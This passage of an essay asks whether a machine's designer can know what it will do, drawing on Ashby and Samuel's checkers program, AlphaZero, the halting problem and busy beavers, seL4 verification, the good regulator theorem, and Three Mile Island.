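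Ashby's view of selection also changed what he meant by design. To him, designing something meant selecting one arrangement from all the possible ones, and it made no difference in principle whether a person or a mechanism did the selecting. He wrote on one of the DAMS cards that design "by me is not essentially different from design by a component".

If that is right, a designer can be responsible for a machine and still have made only a small part of the selection that went into it. The person who specified the solving-machine knows which test the answer has passed, but doesn't know from this what the answer is, why it works, or what else it will do. For example, an economy could meet the unemployment condition by deporting the unemployed.

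### Samuel's checkers program

In 1959, Samuel reported in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* that a computer could learn, in 8 or 10 hours of playing time, to play better than the person who wrote its program. He had already built such a machine when he told Wiener in 1960 that only what someone has put into a machine can come out of it.

Samuel's program looked several moves ahead and scored the positions it reached by adding up weighted features of the board. He supplied a list of 38 features he thought might matter, and the program used 16 at a time. While playing another version of itself, it compared its score for a position with the score it got by looking further ahead, and adjusted the weights to bring the two closer. A feature that repeatedly proved useless went to the bottom of the reserve list, and the next one on the list took its place. There are about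 22 billion ways to choose 16 features from 38, not counting the possible weights. In 1962 a later version won a game against Robert Nealey, a strong American player, though Nealey won the rematch.

Samuel's program partly supports both sides of the Macy dispute. By selecting according to results, it came to play better than Samuel, as Ashby had said a machine could. It did this without a source of noise, as Bigelow had said was possible, because it took new features from a list in a fixed order. Samuel's list still limited the program. It could show that a feature mattered more than he had supposed, but it couldn't add one he had left out, and he regretted not finding a way for it to generate its own.

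That limit made the program fairly easy to understand. Because Samuel had named every feature, he could read the weights to see how much each one counted in the program's play. He could then try giving the features the same importance in his own games, although he couldn't look ahead as quickly or as accurately as the program.

### AlphaZero and the grandmasters

AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, has no such list. Its designers gave it the rules of chess and a neural network whose connections started with random values. It then played millions of games against itself and adjusted the connections according to the results. During training it also added noise to its choice of moves, so that it would sometimes try moves it would otherwise have neglected. It soon played far better than any human, including its designers. AlphaZero is very close to the machine Ashby described in 1952,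 and it settles his question of whether a machine can outplay its designer.

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (PNAS, 2025), Lisa Schut and colleagues tested whether people can learn what AlphaZero has found. They looked for patterns in the network's internal activity that distinguished the line of play AlphaZero chose from lines it had considered and rejected. They treated each pattern as a possible concept, although none came with a name.

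Most patterns of this kind are useless to a student, so the researchers filtered them. To check that a concept could be taught, they trained a weaker version of the network on positions that illustrated it, then tested whether that version chose better moves in other positions of the same type. To check that a concept was new, they compared it with the patterns the network showed on positions from human games, and discarded it if human play already accounted for it.

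Four grandmasters then worked through puzzles built from the remaining concepts. They first attempted a set without help, then studied AlphaZero's moves for those positions and the continuations it had calculated, and finally attempted new puzzles on the same concepts. All four chose AlphaZero's moves more often in the last set than in the first, with gains of about 6 to 42 percentage points.

The study had four players and only about a dozen puzzles in each stage, so the smallest of these gains amounts to one extra puzzle. No comparison group practised without seeing AlphaZero's moves, so some of the improvement may have come from familiarity with the type of puzzle. But the players were among the best in the world, and practice alone can't easily explain why all four improved within one short study.

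None of the four grandmasters had helped to design AlphaZero. They could learn from its moves because they already knew a great deal about chess. An engineer who knew every line of the training program but played like a beginner would probably have learnt nothing from the same puzzles. The grandmasters also learnt from examples, not from a sentence like the one about odd and even numbers that explains the parity checker. The researchers had kept only concepts that another network could learn, so we can infer little from the result about the concepts they discarded.

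## Behaviour that cannot be worked out from the design

AlphaZero's designers did not choose its connections, so their ignorance counts against step 1 of the maker's argument as much as against step 3. The fairest test of step 3 is a machine whose designer wrote every rule, knows the starting state and allows no outside input. Everything such a machine does follows from what the designer knows, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that there is no general method for answering some questions about these machines.

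### The halting problem

A program that counts down from ten will stop, but one that searches for an odd number divisible by two will run forever. The halting problem is to determine, from a program's full text and its input, whether it will ever stop. Running the program gives the answer only if it stops, because a program still running after a year might stop in the next minute or never.

Suppose a program, Checker, can always determine correctly whether a given program would stop on a given input. A second program, Contrary, takes the text of any program and uses Checker to determine whether that program would stop if it received its own text as input. If the answer is yes, Contrary loops forever, and if the answer is no, it stops at once.

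The programmer now gives Contrary its own text as input. If Checker outputs that Contrary will stop, Contrary runs forever, and if Checker outputs that Contrary will run forever, Contrary stops, so Checker is wrong either way. Since Contrary would be easy to write if Checker existed, Checker can't exist. The argument holds even if the programmer can read every line of both programs.

Quanta Magazine (2025) explains that any method that works for some programs will fail for others, but adds that in some cases no method will work. The second claim is misleading if applied to a single program. Any one program either stops or runs forever, so either a program that always prints "stops" or one that always prints "runs forever" is right about it, though it can be hard to know which. A question is undecidable only if it covers infinitely many cases and no single procedure answers them all correctly.

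### Rice's theorem

Designers usually want to know more about a program than whether it stops. In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice published a theorem that extends Turing's result about halting to every non-trivial property of what programs compute. A property is non-trivial in this sense, which is unrelated to von Foerster's, if some programs have it and others don't. The encyclopedia entry *Halting problem* presents the theorem as a consequence of Turing's result.

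Suppose someone has a method for recognising programs that square their input. To find out whether some program P stops, a programmer writes a new program that first runs P, discards the result, and then squares its own input. The new program squares every number if P stops, and never produces an output if P doesn't. The method for recognising squaring programs would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible. The same argument applies to recognising programs that calculate a tax or choose a chess move.

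Some questions fall outside the theorem, such as whether a program has more than a hundred lines or stops within a thousand steps. For the questions it does cover, the theorem rules out only a method that works for all programs. A designer can often still prove that a particular program squares its input.

Nobody has shown that human insight can do better than the methods Turing and Rice were writing about, which a machine could follow. A defender of step 3 might still hope that it can, but mathematicians have struggled to work out the behaviour even of machines whose full description fits on a card.

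### Busy beavers

Turing imagined a machine that works on an endless tape divided into cells, each holding a 0 or a 1. The machine reads one cell at a time, and a table specifies what it writes there, whether it moves left or right, and which state it enters next. Researchers count only the lettered states in the table, although the machine also carries over its position and everything on the tape from one step to the next.

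In 1962 the mathematician Tibor Radó asked how many steps a Turing machine with a given number of states can run on a blank tape before it stops, excluding machines that never stop. The machines that run longest are called busy beavers, and they run for 1, 6, 21 and 107 steps with one, two, three and four states. No program can calculate the maximum for every number of states, because it would solve the halting problem for blank tapes, which is undecidable. Anyone who knew the maximum for a machine's size could run the machine for that many steps and, if it was still going, conclude that it would never stop.

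In 1989 Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a five-state machine that stops after 47,176,870 steps. In 2024 a group of mostly amateur researchers proved that no five-state machine runs longer before stopping. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) describes the proof. About 17 trillion tables are possible, but many behave alike or differ only in entries that the machine never uses, so the proof only had to establish whether each of 181,385,789 machines stops. A program called Coq checked the reasoning. According to the July 2026 issue of *TMBR*, BusyBeaverWiki's newsletter for this research, contributors have since translated the whole proof for a second checker, Lean, with help from the AI model Claude.

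With six states, the known runs are far longer. In June 2025 a contributor known as mxdys found a machine that stops only after more steps than a tower of eleven million tens (10 to the power 10 to the power 10, and so on). Nine days later the same person found one that runs much longer before stopping. But nobody knows whether some of the other machines stop at all, which is the biggest obstacle to finding the six-state maximum. The best known of these is Antihydra, whose complete table is below.

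| State | If the cell holds 0 | If the cell holds 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A | write 1, go right, enter B | write 1, go right, stay in A |
| B | write 0, go left, enter C | write 1, go left, enter E |
| C | write 1, go left, enter D | write 1, go left, stay in C |
| D | write 1, go left, enter A | write 0, go left, enter B |
| E | write 1, go left, enter F | write 1, go right, stay in E |
| F | stop | write 0, go right, enter A |

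Antihydra starts in state A on a blank tape, so it writes a 1, moves right and enters B. There it finds a 0, leaves it unchanged, moves left and enters C. A person could continue like this for hours without understanding what the machine was doing. In *Why Busy Beaver Hunters Fear the Antihydra*, Brubaker compares such a description to explaining a pocket calculator by its transistors.

BusyBeaverWiki's *Antihydra* gives a good, full explanation of how the Antihydra machine works. In effect, the machine starts with the number 8 and a counter at 0. If the number is even, the counter goes up by 2, and if it is odd, the counter goes down by 1. The machine then increases the number by half, rounding the result down. The first six numbers are 8, 12, 18, 27, 40 and 60, which take the counter to 2, 4, 6, 5, 7 and 9. The machine stops if the counter ever reaches −1, which happens only if there have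 been more than twice as many odd numbers as even ones.

People have used this shorter rule to follow Antihydra through 2³⁸ (about 275 billion) numbers. By then the number takes up about 20 gigabytes, and the count of steps the machine in the table would have taken has about 97 billion digits. The counter has passed 2³⁷. If odd and even numbers came up like heads and tails, a counter at 0 would have about a 62 per cent chance of ever reaching −1. At 9 the chance would be less than 1 per cent, and at the counter's current value it would be less than 1 in 10 to the power 28 billion. Almost everyone who studies Antihydra therefore expects it to run forever. But the numbers aren't random, and nobody has proved that they never produce a long enough run of odd ones. At the end of October 2026, BusyBeaverWiki still listed the problem as unsolved.

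A person who could recite Antihydra's table, starting state and explanation would therefore still not know one consequence, which is whether it ever stops. The builder of the parity checker could work out every consequence but had no explanation. iXBT's *ИИ Google DeepMind самостоятельно вывел и доказал математические закономерности* (2026), a Russian news report, describes an AI system from Google DeepMind and the University of Cambridge that found and proved short rules for eleven more six-state machines. It is still unknown whether any of the eleven stops. BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)* listed 1,303 undecided machines on 30 October 2026, or 608 if equivalent ones count once.

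### Open questions and unprovable answers

A better idea may answer an open question about a machine's behaviour. In 2016 Adam Yedidia and Scott Aaronson designed a Turing machine with 5,372 states that stops only if the Riemann hypothesis is false. The hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, was still unproven, so the designers did not know whether the machine would stop, even though they had its whole table. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* reports that on 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, produced a proof of the hypothesis with Claude. The proof contains 17 million lines of Lean, and two independent groups have confirmed it, so the machine will never stop. Somebody may settle Antihydra in the same way.

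A programmer can write a program that works through every proof from a chosen set of axioms and stops if it finds a contradiction. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that a consistent set of axioms strong enough for ordinary arithmetic can't be used to prove its own consistency. So if the chosen axioms are consistent and strong enough for arithmetic, the program will run forever, but nobody can prove from those axioms that it will.

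Such machines can be fairly small. ZFC, the axioms of set theory that most mathematicians accept, can't settle the longest run of a 748-state machine. The result is Stefan O'Rear's, and Aaronson, in *Life, blogging, and the Busy Beaver function go on*, credits Johannes Riebel's bachelor's thesis with the first careful account of it. The February 2026 issue of BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* reports a 493-state machine for which even a stronger set of axioms can't settle whether it halts. Accepting more axioms may answer the question about one machine, but a programmer can then write another that searches the new axioms for contradictions. Nobody knows whether Antihydra is such a machine.

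### Computational irreducibility

A designer can find out what a machine will do in its first billion steps by running it. In 1985 the physicist Stephen Wolfram called a process computationally irreducible if no method can find its outcome with much less work than going through the steps.

His favourite examples are rows of black and white cells, where a simple rule produces each row from the one before. Suppose the first row has a single black cell. Under the rule he numbered 90, a cell is black only if exactly one of its two neighbours was black in the previous row. After 1,024 steps the row has just two black cells, 1,024 places to the left and right of the first. The same pattern occurs at every power of two, so a person can work out those rows without computing the ones in between.

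Under rule 30, a cell turns black if either its left neighbour was black or at least one of the cell itself and its right neighbour was, but not both. The middle cell goes black, black, white, black, black, black, white, white, and continues with no obvious pattern. Finding its colour after 1,000 steps by applying the rule step by step takes about a million single-cell updates. Wolfram thinks there is no real shortcut, but he had not proved it by 2019, when he offered a prize for settling the question.

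Irreducibility differs from undecidability because running an irreducible process always gives the answer eventually. A question about a machine can also remain open even when the machine has shortcuts. Antihydra's rule about odd and even numbers skips an enormous number of steps, and Greg Kuperberg has written a program that speeds up the remaining arithmetic, but it is still unknown whether the machine stops.

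Chaos is a different problem, because a chaotic system can be unpredictable even when there is an exact shortcut for calculating its later states. One example is the rule that doubles a number and drops any whole part. In binary, each doubling removes the first digit after the point, so the value after a million doublings is made up of the starting value's digits from the million-and-first onwards. An observer can't predict that value because nobody can measure the starting value precisely enough. Rule 30 doesn't have this measurement problem, because the designer knows the colour of every cell in the first row.

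### Von Foerster's comparison

Von Foerster's "analytical problem", in which an outsider tries to work out a machine's table, differs from the "halting problem" in computer science, in which the table is known and the question is whether the machine will ever stop. He thought the two were the same, and equated both with the "decision problem" in logic. Antihydra's table is already known, so there is nothing left to identify, while someone trying to work out the table of the Ashby box may not care whether it ever stops.

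The two problems are also hard for different reasons. Von Foerster's machines have a fixed, finite number of internal states, and by Moore's result a finite experiment can identify many of them if the experimenter knows a limit on that number. The experiment may take far too long, but it is wrong to call the problem "unsolvable in principle". A Turing machine has an endless tape, so it can get into an unlimited number of situations.

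Von Foerster's comparison works better for a box that might contain any computer program. In the 1960s E. Mark Gold showed that no procedure that watches the outputs is guaranteed to eventually settle on a correct description of the program inside, even if the box can only contain programs that always give an answer. This is a limit in principle, but von Foerster didn't argue for it, and his counting formulas don't apply to it.

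The decision problem is closer to the maker's argument than to his own. The problem is to find a method for determining whether a given conclusion follows from given premises. Turing and, independently, Alonzo Church proved in 1936 that no such method exists. If step 3 means that designers have a reliable way to work out whatever follows from what they know, this result contradicts it.

### Real machines are finite

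Halting is decidable for every real computer, because no real machine has an endless tape. A computer with a fixed memory and no further input has a finite number of internal states, so, like the anagram machine with 24 states, it must either stop or start repeating itself within that number of steps. A tester can detect a loop without recording the states by starting two copies together and running one twice as fast. If the machine is in a loop, the two copies will eventually be in the same state again.

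The objection is correct, but it helps designers very little. One kilobyte of memory contains 8,192 bits, so it has 2⁸¹⁹² possible states, or about 10²⁴⁶⁶. Going through them all at a billion a second would take more than 10²⁴⁴⁹ years.

Some programs with a kilobyte of memory are still easy to understand. If a program treats its memory as a single long number and keeps adding 1, it will pass through every state, and its designer can say at once when it will reach the last. The designer of a less orderly program may have no similar way to work out what it will do, and in that case the guarantee that it will either stop or repeat is useless.

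Turing's argument also has a version with a time limit. Suppose Checker can always predict in less than a second whether a program will finish within a minute on a particular computer. Contrary can run Checker on its own code and then do the opposite, by waiting for two minutes if the answer is yes and stopping immediately if it is no. Therefore, no program can reliably make such predictions about every program that runs on the same computer and is large enough to contain a copy of it. A much faster computer could still make them by running the programs first.

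Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns used this idea in 1965 to prove that some problems a computer can solve in a given time cannot be solved much faster. So some computations have no large shortcut, whether or not rule 30 is one of them.

### Programs that people can prove things about

A better objection is that designers don't have to write arbitrary programs. For example, if they allow only loops whose number of repetitions is fixed before the loop starts, every program they write will stop.

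Some general questions are undecidable even for programs in which the number of times each loop repeats is fixed before the loop starts. For any program P, a programmer can use such loops to write a second program that takes a number, runs P for that many steps, and outputs 1 if P has stopped by then and 0 if it hasn't. The second program always stops, but it outputs 1 for some number only if P eventually stops. No method can tell for every P whether it stops, so no method can tell for every program of this restricted type whether it ever outputs 1.

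Designers can also write one program with great care and prove what they need to know about it. The best-known example is seL4, a kernel, which is the part of an operating system that controls access to memory and the processor. Gerwin Klein and his colleagues reported in 2009 that they had proved its code correct. The kernel had about 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code. The proof had about 200,000 lines, and a computer checked it.

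The team proved that the C code does only what a separate, more abstract description of the kernel allows. The kernel will therefore never crash or get stuck in an endless loop, whatever sequence of requests other programs make. Rice's theorem doesn't rule this out, because the team needed a proof only for their own program and had designed it with the proof in mind.

The proof depended on the assumptions that the hardware worked, that the compiler translated the C code correctly, and that the assembly code and the kernel's startup code were correct. Later work removed the need to trust the compiler on some processors. The abstract description could also be wrong by allowing something nobody wanted.

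Designing and writing the kernel took about two person-years, while the proof took about twenty, including nine spent on tools that other projects could reuse. Early use of the kernel had uncovered 16 faults in the code, and the proof uncovered another 144. This is rather strong evidence against step 3. The designers were experts who had written a short program and knew it line by line, but they learned much of what followed from it only by doing the proof.

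The proof gave the designers only the consequences they had asked about. Suppose one program on a computer running seL4 applies Antihydra's rule about odd and even numbers, while another stores medical records. A further proof from 2011 shows that the first program can never alter the second one's data if the access rights are set up properly and the assumptions hold. The designers can find out what the first program will do in its next million steps by running them, and they know that its growing number will eventually fill whatever memory it has. They can't say whether the counter would ever reach −1 on a computer with unlimited memory. If customers can install their own programs, the designers also have no method for working out what every one of those programs computes. For some programs, the quickest way to find out what will happen in the next hour is to let them run for an hour.

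## How much must be known to control a system with many parts

Running a program once shows what it does in one case. Designers usually want to know what a system will do in every case it might meet, and the number of cases grows much faster than the number of parts. In the 1960s Ashby asked how far this growth limits what anyone can learn about a large system. He had already worked out a separate limit on what a controller can do.

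### Four hundred lamps

Ashby used "variety" to mean either the number of distinguishable possibilities or the logarithm of that number to base 2, which gives the variety in bits. Fischer (2018), in *Transcomputability, (Glanville's corollary of) Ashby's law of requisite variety and epistemic processes*, quotes a journal note in which Ashby wrote that he wanted "something I can count". The three lamps of a British traffic light could show eight patterns (3 bits), but the light uses only four (2 bits). Ashby called such a restriction a constraint. The count also depends on the observer. An electrician distinguishes two states of a telegraph line, while a clerk who reads Morse code distinguishes dozens of symbols.

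Ashby illustrated large variety with a square of 20 by 20 lamps, each either on or off. The panel would be easy to build, but its 400 lamps have 2⁴⁰⁰ possible patterns, or about 2.6 × 10¹²⁰.

Ashby argued that no computer could go through them all, using a limit that Hans Bremermann (1962) had derived from physics. A computer has to represent information physically, for example by different levels of energy. The energy in a mass *m* is at most *mc*², and by Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, telling apart two levels that differ by Δ*E* takes a time of at least about *h*/Δ*E*, where *h* is Planck's constant. These two limits allow about *mc*²/*h* bits per second, which is 1.4 × 10⁴⁷ for one gram. Bremermann rounded this up to 2 × 10⁴⁷ and called it a conjecture because his argument had some gaps. In 1998 Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin proved a limit on how fast any physical system can pass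 through distinguishable states. For one gram it is about 5 × 10⁴⁷ steps per second, close to Bremermann's figure.

A computer with the mass of the Earth (6 × 10²⁷ grams) that ran for ten billion years, about twice the Earth's age, could process roughly 4 × 10⁹² bits. Writers usually round this to 10⁹³. Going through every lamp pattern would take more than 10²⁷ such computers, even at one bit per pattern. A system with about 308 two-state parts, or 93 ten-state parts, has enough possible states to reach the limit.

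Ashby preferred the rounder figure of 10¹⁰⁰ for anything material. He described the systems theorist as someone with resources below that figure and problems far above it. Most questions about the panel are too long to write down. A yes-or-no question about its patterns divides them into two groups, and writing down an arbitrary division would take 2⁴⁰⁰ digits, far more than the number of atoms in the universe. People ask only the tiny minority of questions that have short descriptions, such as whether more than half the lamps are on.

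The limit applies only to examining the cases one by one. Suppose the designer has wired the panel so that every row always has an even number of lit lamps. This still leaves about 10¹¹⁴ patterns, too many for any computer to search for one with exactly 201 lamps lit. But the designer can see at once that none exists, because even numbers never add up to an odd one. Bremermann similarly wrote that such problems "will not be solved by sheer data processing quantity" and that people would have to look for refinements and tricks.

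The limit doesn't prevent anyone from controlling the panel either. Glanville had argued that it did, because the universe has no room to mark each of the panel's states. Fischer answers that nobody needs to mark them. A person with 400 switches can produce any pattern by making 400 choices, without having seen the other patterns, whereas checking every pattern takes 2⁴⁰⁰ steps. Fischer's laptop screen had about five million pixels with 30 bits of colour each, and a small device inside set all of them 60 times a second.

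### The law of requisite variety

In *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, Ashby used a game to work out how many different responses a controller needs. One player, the disturbance, picks a row of a table. The other player, the regulator, sees the row and picks a column, and the letter where they meet is the outcome. The regulator's goal is to keep the number of different outcomes as small as possible.

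| Disturbance | Response α | Response β | Response γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Q | Q | P |
| 2 | P | R | Q |
| 3 | S | P | T |
| 4 | U | U | S |
| 5 | V | W | U |
| 6 | X | Y | Y |
| 7 | T | Z | X |
| 8 | L | L | L |
| 9 | M | N | M |

No letter occurs twice in the same column, so a regulator that never changes its response lets all nine disturbances through as nine different outcomes. Since there are three columns, a letter can serve for at most three rows, and nine rows need at least three letters. In general, the number of outcomes can't be smaller than the number of disturbances divided by the number of responses. With variety in bits, the division becomes a subtraction:

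*V*(outcomes) ≥ *V*(disturbances) − *V*(responses)

Ashby named this the law of requisite variety and summed it up as "variety can destroy variety". In *W. Ross Ashby, 1903–1972*, Shalizi calls it a very simple theorem with profound consequences.

Having enough responses doesn't guarantee good control. In this table, which is Ashby's with the rows reordered and the outcomes relabelled, the regulator can't reduce the number of different outcomes below five. It can produce P for the first three disturbances, U for the fourth and fifth, and X for the sixth and seventh, but the last two each add another outcome.

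Ashby's law also assumes that, if the response stays the same, different disturbances produce different outcomes. A tortoise's shell breaks this assumption, because it leaves the tortoise unhurt by many kinds of attack without any response. Ashby contrasted armour with the skill of a fencer who wears none, to whom the law does apply because he has to meet each thrust with the right parry. A thermostat with two states can keep a room within a few degrees, although the air has an enormous number of states, because most of them make no difference to the temperature and the owner tolerates small changes. Pickering (2006) therefore overstates the law in *The Science of the Unknowable* when he writes that a controller needs as much variety as its environment.

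Another of Ashby's examples shows how little a controller may need to understand. A butler expects one of three guests but doesn't know which. Mr A drinks only sherry or wine, Mrs B only gin or brandy, and Mr C only red wine, brandy or sherry. The cellar contains whisky, gin and sherry. The butler can satisfy any of them by serving sherry to the men and gin to Mrs B. He needs those two drinks, a look at the guest and a list of who gets what. He doesn't need to know why Mrs B dislikes sherry, and if someone else wrote the list, he doesn't need to know what else she likes. If the cellar held only whisky, he couldn't satisfy any of the guests, however well he understood them.

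### Must a good regulator be a model?

In the last years of his life, Ashby argued that every good regulator contains something like the butler's list, which links each guest to a drink. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, claim their result shows that anyone who wants to regulate a complex system must model it. They also thought the result gave brain research a theoretical basis, since a brain acts as a regulator that helps keep an organism alive.

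Their theorem is about a system whose states *S* occur with fixed probabilities. A regulator chooses a response *R* with probabilities that depend on the state. The state and the response together determine an outcome *Z*. A regulator is optimal if it minimizes the entropy of *Z*, a measure of how widely the outcomes are spread. The theorem is that "the simplest optimal regulator" follows a mapping from *S* to *R*, meaning that it has exactly one response to each state.

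If an optimal regulator sometimes chose responses that led to different outcomes in the same state, shifting probability towards whichever outcome was already more common would reduce the spread of outcomes, so the regulator would not be optimal. All the responses an optimal regulator uses in a given state must therefore lead to the same outcome, and it can use just one of them without making the results worse.

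If the cellar also contained brandy, a butler who tossed a coin between gin and brandy for Mrs B would do just as well as one who always poured gin. The coin-tosser is optimal but isn't a "model" in the theorem's sense, because Mrs B has no fixed drink. Conant and Ashby accepted such cases and called these regulators "unnecessarily complex". Their title still says "every", and they say in their summary that the regulator will be isomorphic with the system, meaning that the two match one to one. But the butler gives Mr A and Mr C the same drink, so nobody could tell from the drink which of them had come. A brick that holds a door shut in every wind also counts as a model of the wind, because it has exactly one response to each wind.

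In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, John Wentworth (2021) writes that the paper introducing the theorem has possibly "the most misleading title and summary" he has seen on a mathematics paper. *Thoughts on the good regulator theorem* finds the main result correct but trivial. These judgements are harsh but largely fair, because most people who build a model want it to represent the system's parts and answer new questions about them, and the theorem doesn't require such a model.

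Wentworth suggests a repair to the good regulator theorem that does require something closer to a model. If a regulator has to pass its observations through a narrow channel, such as a small memory, before it learns which task it will face, the memory may have to contain a model. For example, a butler who sees a guest arrive and only has to pour a drink later can write down "sherry". If he may also have to choose a seat, a newspaper or a topic of conversation, the shortest useful note is the guest's name. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* removes a different restriction by allowing the outcome to be partly random even when the state and the response are fixed.

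*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) offers a more ambitious repair, covering agents that have an internal state and see only part of their surroundings. It counts an agent as a good regulator if the agent and its environment have at least one set of joint states, all acceptable, that they never leave once in it. An observer can consistently interpret such an agent's internal states as beliefs about the environment, which the agent updates as it senses things.

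Suppose a thermostat switches on when it senses 20 °C and off when it senses 22 °C. The room warms by one degree a minute while the thermostat is on and cools by one degree a minute while it is off. Once this cycle is running, the thermostat is on only when the room is at 20 or 21 °C, and off only when the room is at 21 or 22 °C. An observer can therefore treat the "on" state as the belief that the room is at 20 or 21 °C, and the "off" state as the belief that it is at 21 or 22 °C. When the thermostat senses 22 °C, it switches off, and the new belief fits the reading.

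Virgo and colleagues stress that the observer supplies this interpretation and that the model may be trivial. The brick has only one state, so the observer can attribute only one fixed belief to it, that the wind is within the range it can resist. This explains how Braitenberg's simplest vehicles can do their jobs with no obvious model inside, but it also makes "has a model" a rather weak claim.

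The slogan that every regulator needs an internal model is still in use. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) accepts it and objects only to using it as evidence that machines are conscious. *Verifying Good Regulator Conditions for Hypergraph Observers* (2026) notes that the 1970 version assumes perfect knowledge of the system's state, and builds on the 2025 version instead.

All these theorems concern what a regulator contains, whether or not anyone put it there knowingly. Ashby's homeostat found stable settings that he hadn't chosen, so a regulator can have the right mapping even if its builder doesn't yet know what that mapping is.

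### Simon's near-decomposability

Designers who want to understand a large system usually divide it into pieces. In "The Architecture of Complexity" (1962), the American social scientist Herbert Simon explained when this works. A system of 100 parts has 100 × 99 / 2 = 4,950 pairs of parts that might affect each other. If the parts form ten groups of ten and affect other groups only through the group as a whole, there are 45 pairs inside each group and 45 pairs of groups. The designer then has 450 + 45 = 495 relations to think about, a tenth as many.

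Simon called a system nearly decomposable if the connections between its groups of parts are weak compared with those inside them, but not negligible. His example was a building whose thick-walled rooms are divided into cubicles by thin partitions. Suppose one room has cubicles at 24 °C and 16 °C, and the next has cubicles of the same size at 14 °C and 10 °C. Within an hour or so, the rooms settle near their own averages of 20 °C and 12 °C, almost unaffected by each other. Over the following day, heat passes through the thick wall until both are near 16 °C. An engineer can predict this slower change from the two room averages alone.

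Simon expected many systems to be built from stable sub-units, and he explained why by imagining two watchmakers. Their watches have 1,000 parts each, and an unfinished assembly falls apart if its maker puts it down. One builds each watch in a single run. The other builds stable units of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger unit, and makes a watch from ten of the larger units. If there is a 1 per cent chance of an interruption with each part, the first finishes about one attempt in 23,000, while the second completes about nine out of ten units. Simon suggested that evolution favours systems with stable sub-units for the same reason. He also admitted that people may fail to notice or understand complex systems that lack this structure, which would make it seem more common than it is.

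Dividing a system can go wrong when a good result depends on two parts changing together. Bremermann gives an example with two switches. The score is ½ with both off, 0 with only one on, and 1 with both on. Someone who starts with both off and tests the switches separately will find that each change lowers the score, and will never reach the best setting. Bremermann had the same trouble when he tried to solve equations on a computer using a simple imitation of evolution. The program kept getting stuck at points where no single change helped.

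The reduction from 4,950 relations to 495 also depends on parts in different groups not affecting each other directly. In Simon's arrangement, the designer replaces the 4,500 pairs of parts in different groups with 45 relations between groups. If two of those parts do affect each other directly, for example because one leaks onto the other, the relation won't be on the designer's list. Accidents often involve more than two parts, and 100 parts can form 161,700 combinations of three.

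### Three Mile Island

Charles Perrow, an American sociologist, made such hidden connections the centre of his book *Normal Accidents* (1984). His main case was the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. At about four in the morning, the pumps supplying water to the steam generators stopped. Backup pumps started, but valves left closed after recent maintenance blocked their pipes. Pressure in the reactor rose, and a relief valve opened, as it should have, but then stuck open. When the valve's light on the control panel went out, the operators thought the valve had closed, but it meant only that the controls had signalled the valve to close.

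Cooling water escaped for more than two hours. The operators had no gauge for the water above the fuel, so they relied on the level in the pressuriser, a tank connected to the cooling circuit. That level normally falls when the circuit loses water, but the stuck valve was at the top of the tank, and the level rose as steam escaped through it, even while the reactor was emptying. The operators had learnt never to let the tank fill completely, so they cut back the emergency pumps that were replacing the lost water, and about half of the core melted.

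Perrow argued that such accidents are "normal" in systems with two properties, meaning that they are to be expected even if they are rare. The first property is interactive complexity, where parts affect one another in ways that are unfamiliar and hard to see. The second is tight coupling, where one event follows another quickly and there is little slack. A reactor's fuel goes on producing heat after the operators shut it down, so they can't pause the process while they think. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so a mistake with one course rarely disrupts the others. Perrow also doubted that better management could solve the problem, because complexity requires people on the spot to use their own judgement, which conflicts with the strict central control that tight coupling requires.

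The Three Mile Island accident is good evidence that operators can have a detailed design of their machine and still not know its present state, but it is weaker evidence that nobody could have foreseen what happened. In September 1977 the same type of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, which had a reactor from the same manufacturer. The pressuriser misled the operators there too, and they cut back the emergency pumps. The plant was running at low power, and they found the open valve after about twenty minutes. An engineer at the manufacturer warned colleagues in writing that such an event could uncover the core in other circumstances. The warning did not reach Three Mile Island, so the failure was partly one of communication.

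Researchers at Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, replied to Perrow by studying organisations that ran dangerous systems with few serious accidents. They spent time with air traffic controllers, at a nuclear power station and on American aircraft carriers. On a carrier, they found constant training, several people watching the same operation, and a habit of reporting mistakes. Orders normally came down through the ranks, but anyone on deck who saw a danger could stop a landing. This partly answers Perrow's doubt about management, because the crews switched between central control and local judgement.

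The evidence for high reliability is hard to interpret because an organisation with few accidents may be careful or may have been lucky. Scott Sagan compared the two views in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of American nuclear weapons, and found many more close calls than the public record had suggested. During the Cuban missile crisis, a radar station reported a missile launch from Cuba because operators were running a test tape of such an attack just as a satellite appeared over the horizon. Aircraft carriers also repeat the same operations thousands of times and can send a plane round for another landing attempt, so errors are easier to recover from than in a reactor losing water. The Berkeley studies therefore show that practice can reveal many interactions that a design leaves out, provided that crews can get that practice and survive it.

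### Beer's pond

As Pickering explains, the British management consultant Stafford Beer (1926–2002) held that the brain, the firm and the economy belong to a class of "exceedingly complex systems" that are unknowable in principle. He thought these systems could always surprise people, however much data they collected, so people could only learn to cope with them in practice, as events happened. Pickering sympathises with this view and sees the homeostat as its emblem, because the device adapted to disturbances without first representing them.

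Beer tried to put the idea into practice in the steel industry, and by 1960 he had set up a partial version of a self-adjusting factory at Templeborough Rolling Mills. Every day clerks reduced figures such as tons bought and cash at the bank to twelve variables, six for the state of the mill and six for its economic environment. A machine modelled on the homeostat was supposed to keep the two sets in balance, but it didn't exist yet, so the managers went on making the decisions.

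Beer wanted to make this artificial brain from something with a great deal of variety that nobody would have to plan. With ordinary components, he complained, "we have got to design the damn thing". So he looked for living systems that already regulated themselves. He tried to get water fleas to eat iron filings so that magnets could influence them, and he tried to communicate with single-celled organisms using light. He then set up a tank containing a pond community, including a leech, and reported in 1962 that he occasionally tinkered with it in the middle of the night.

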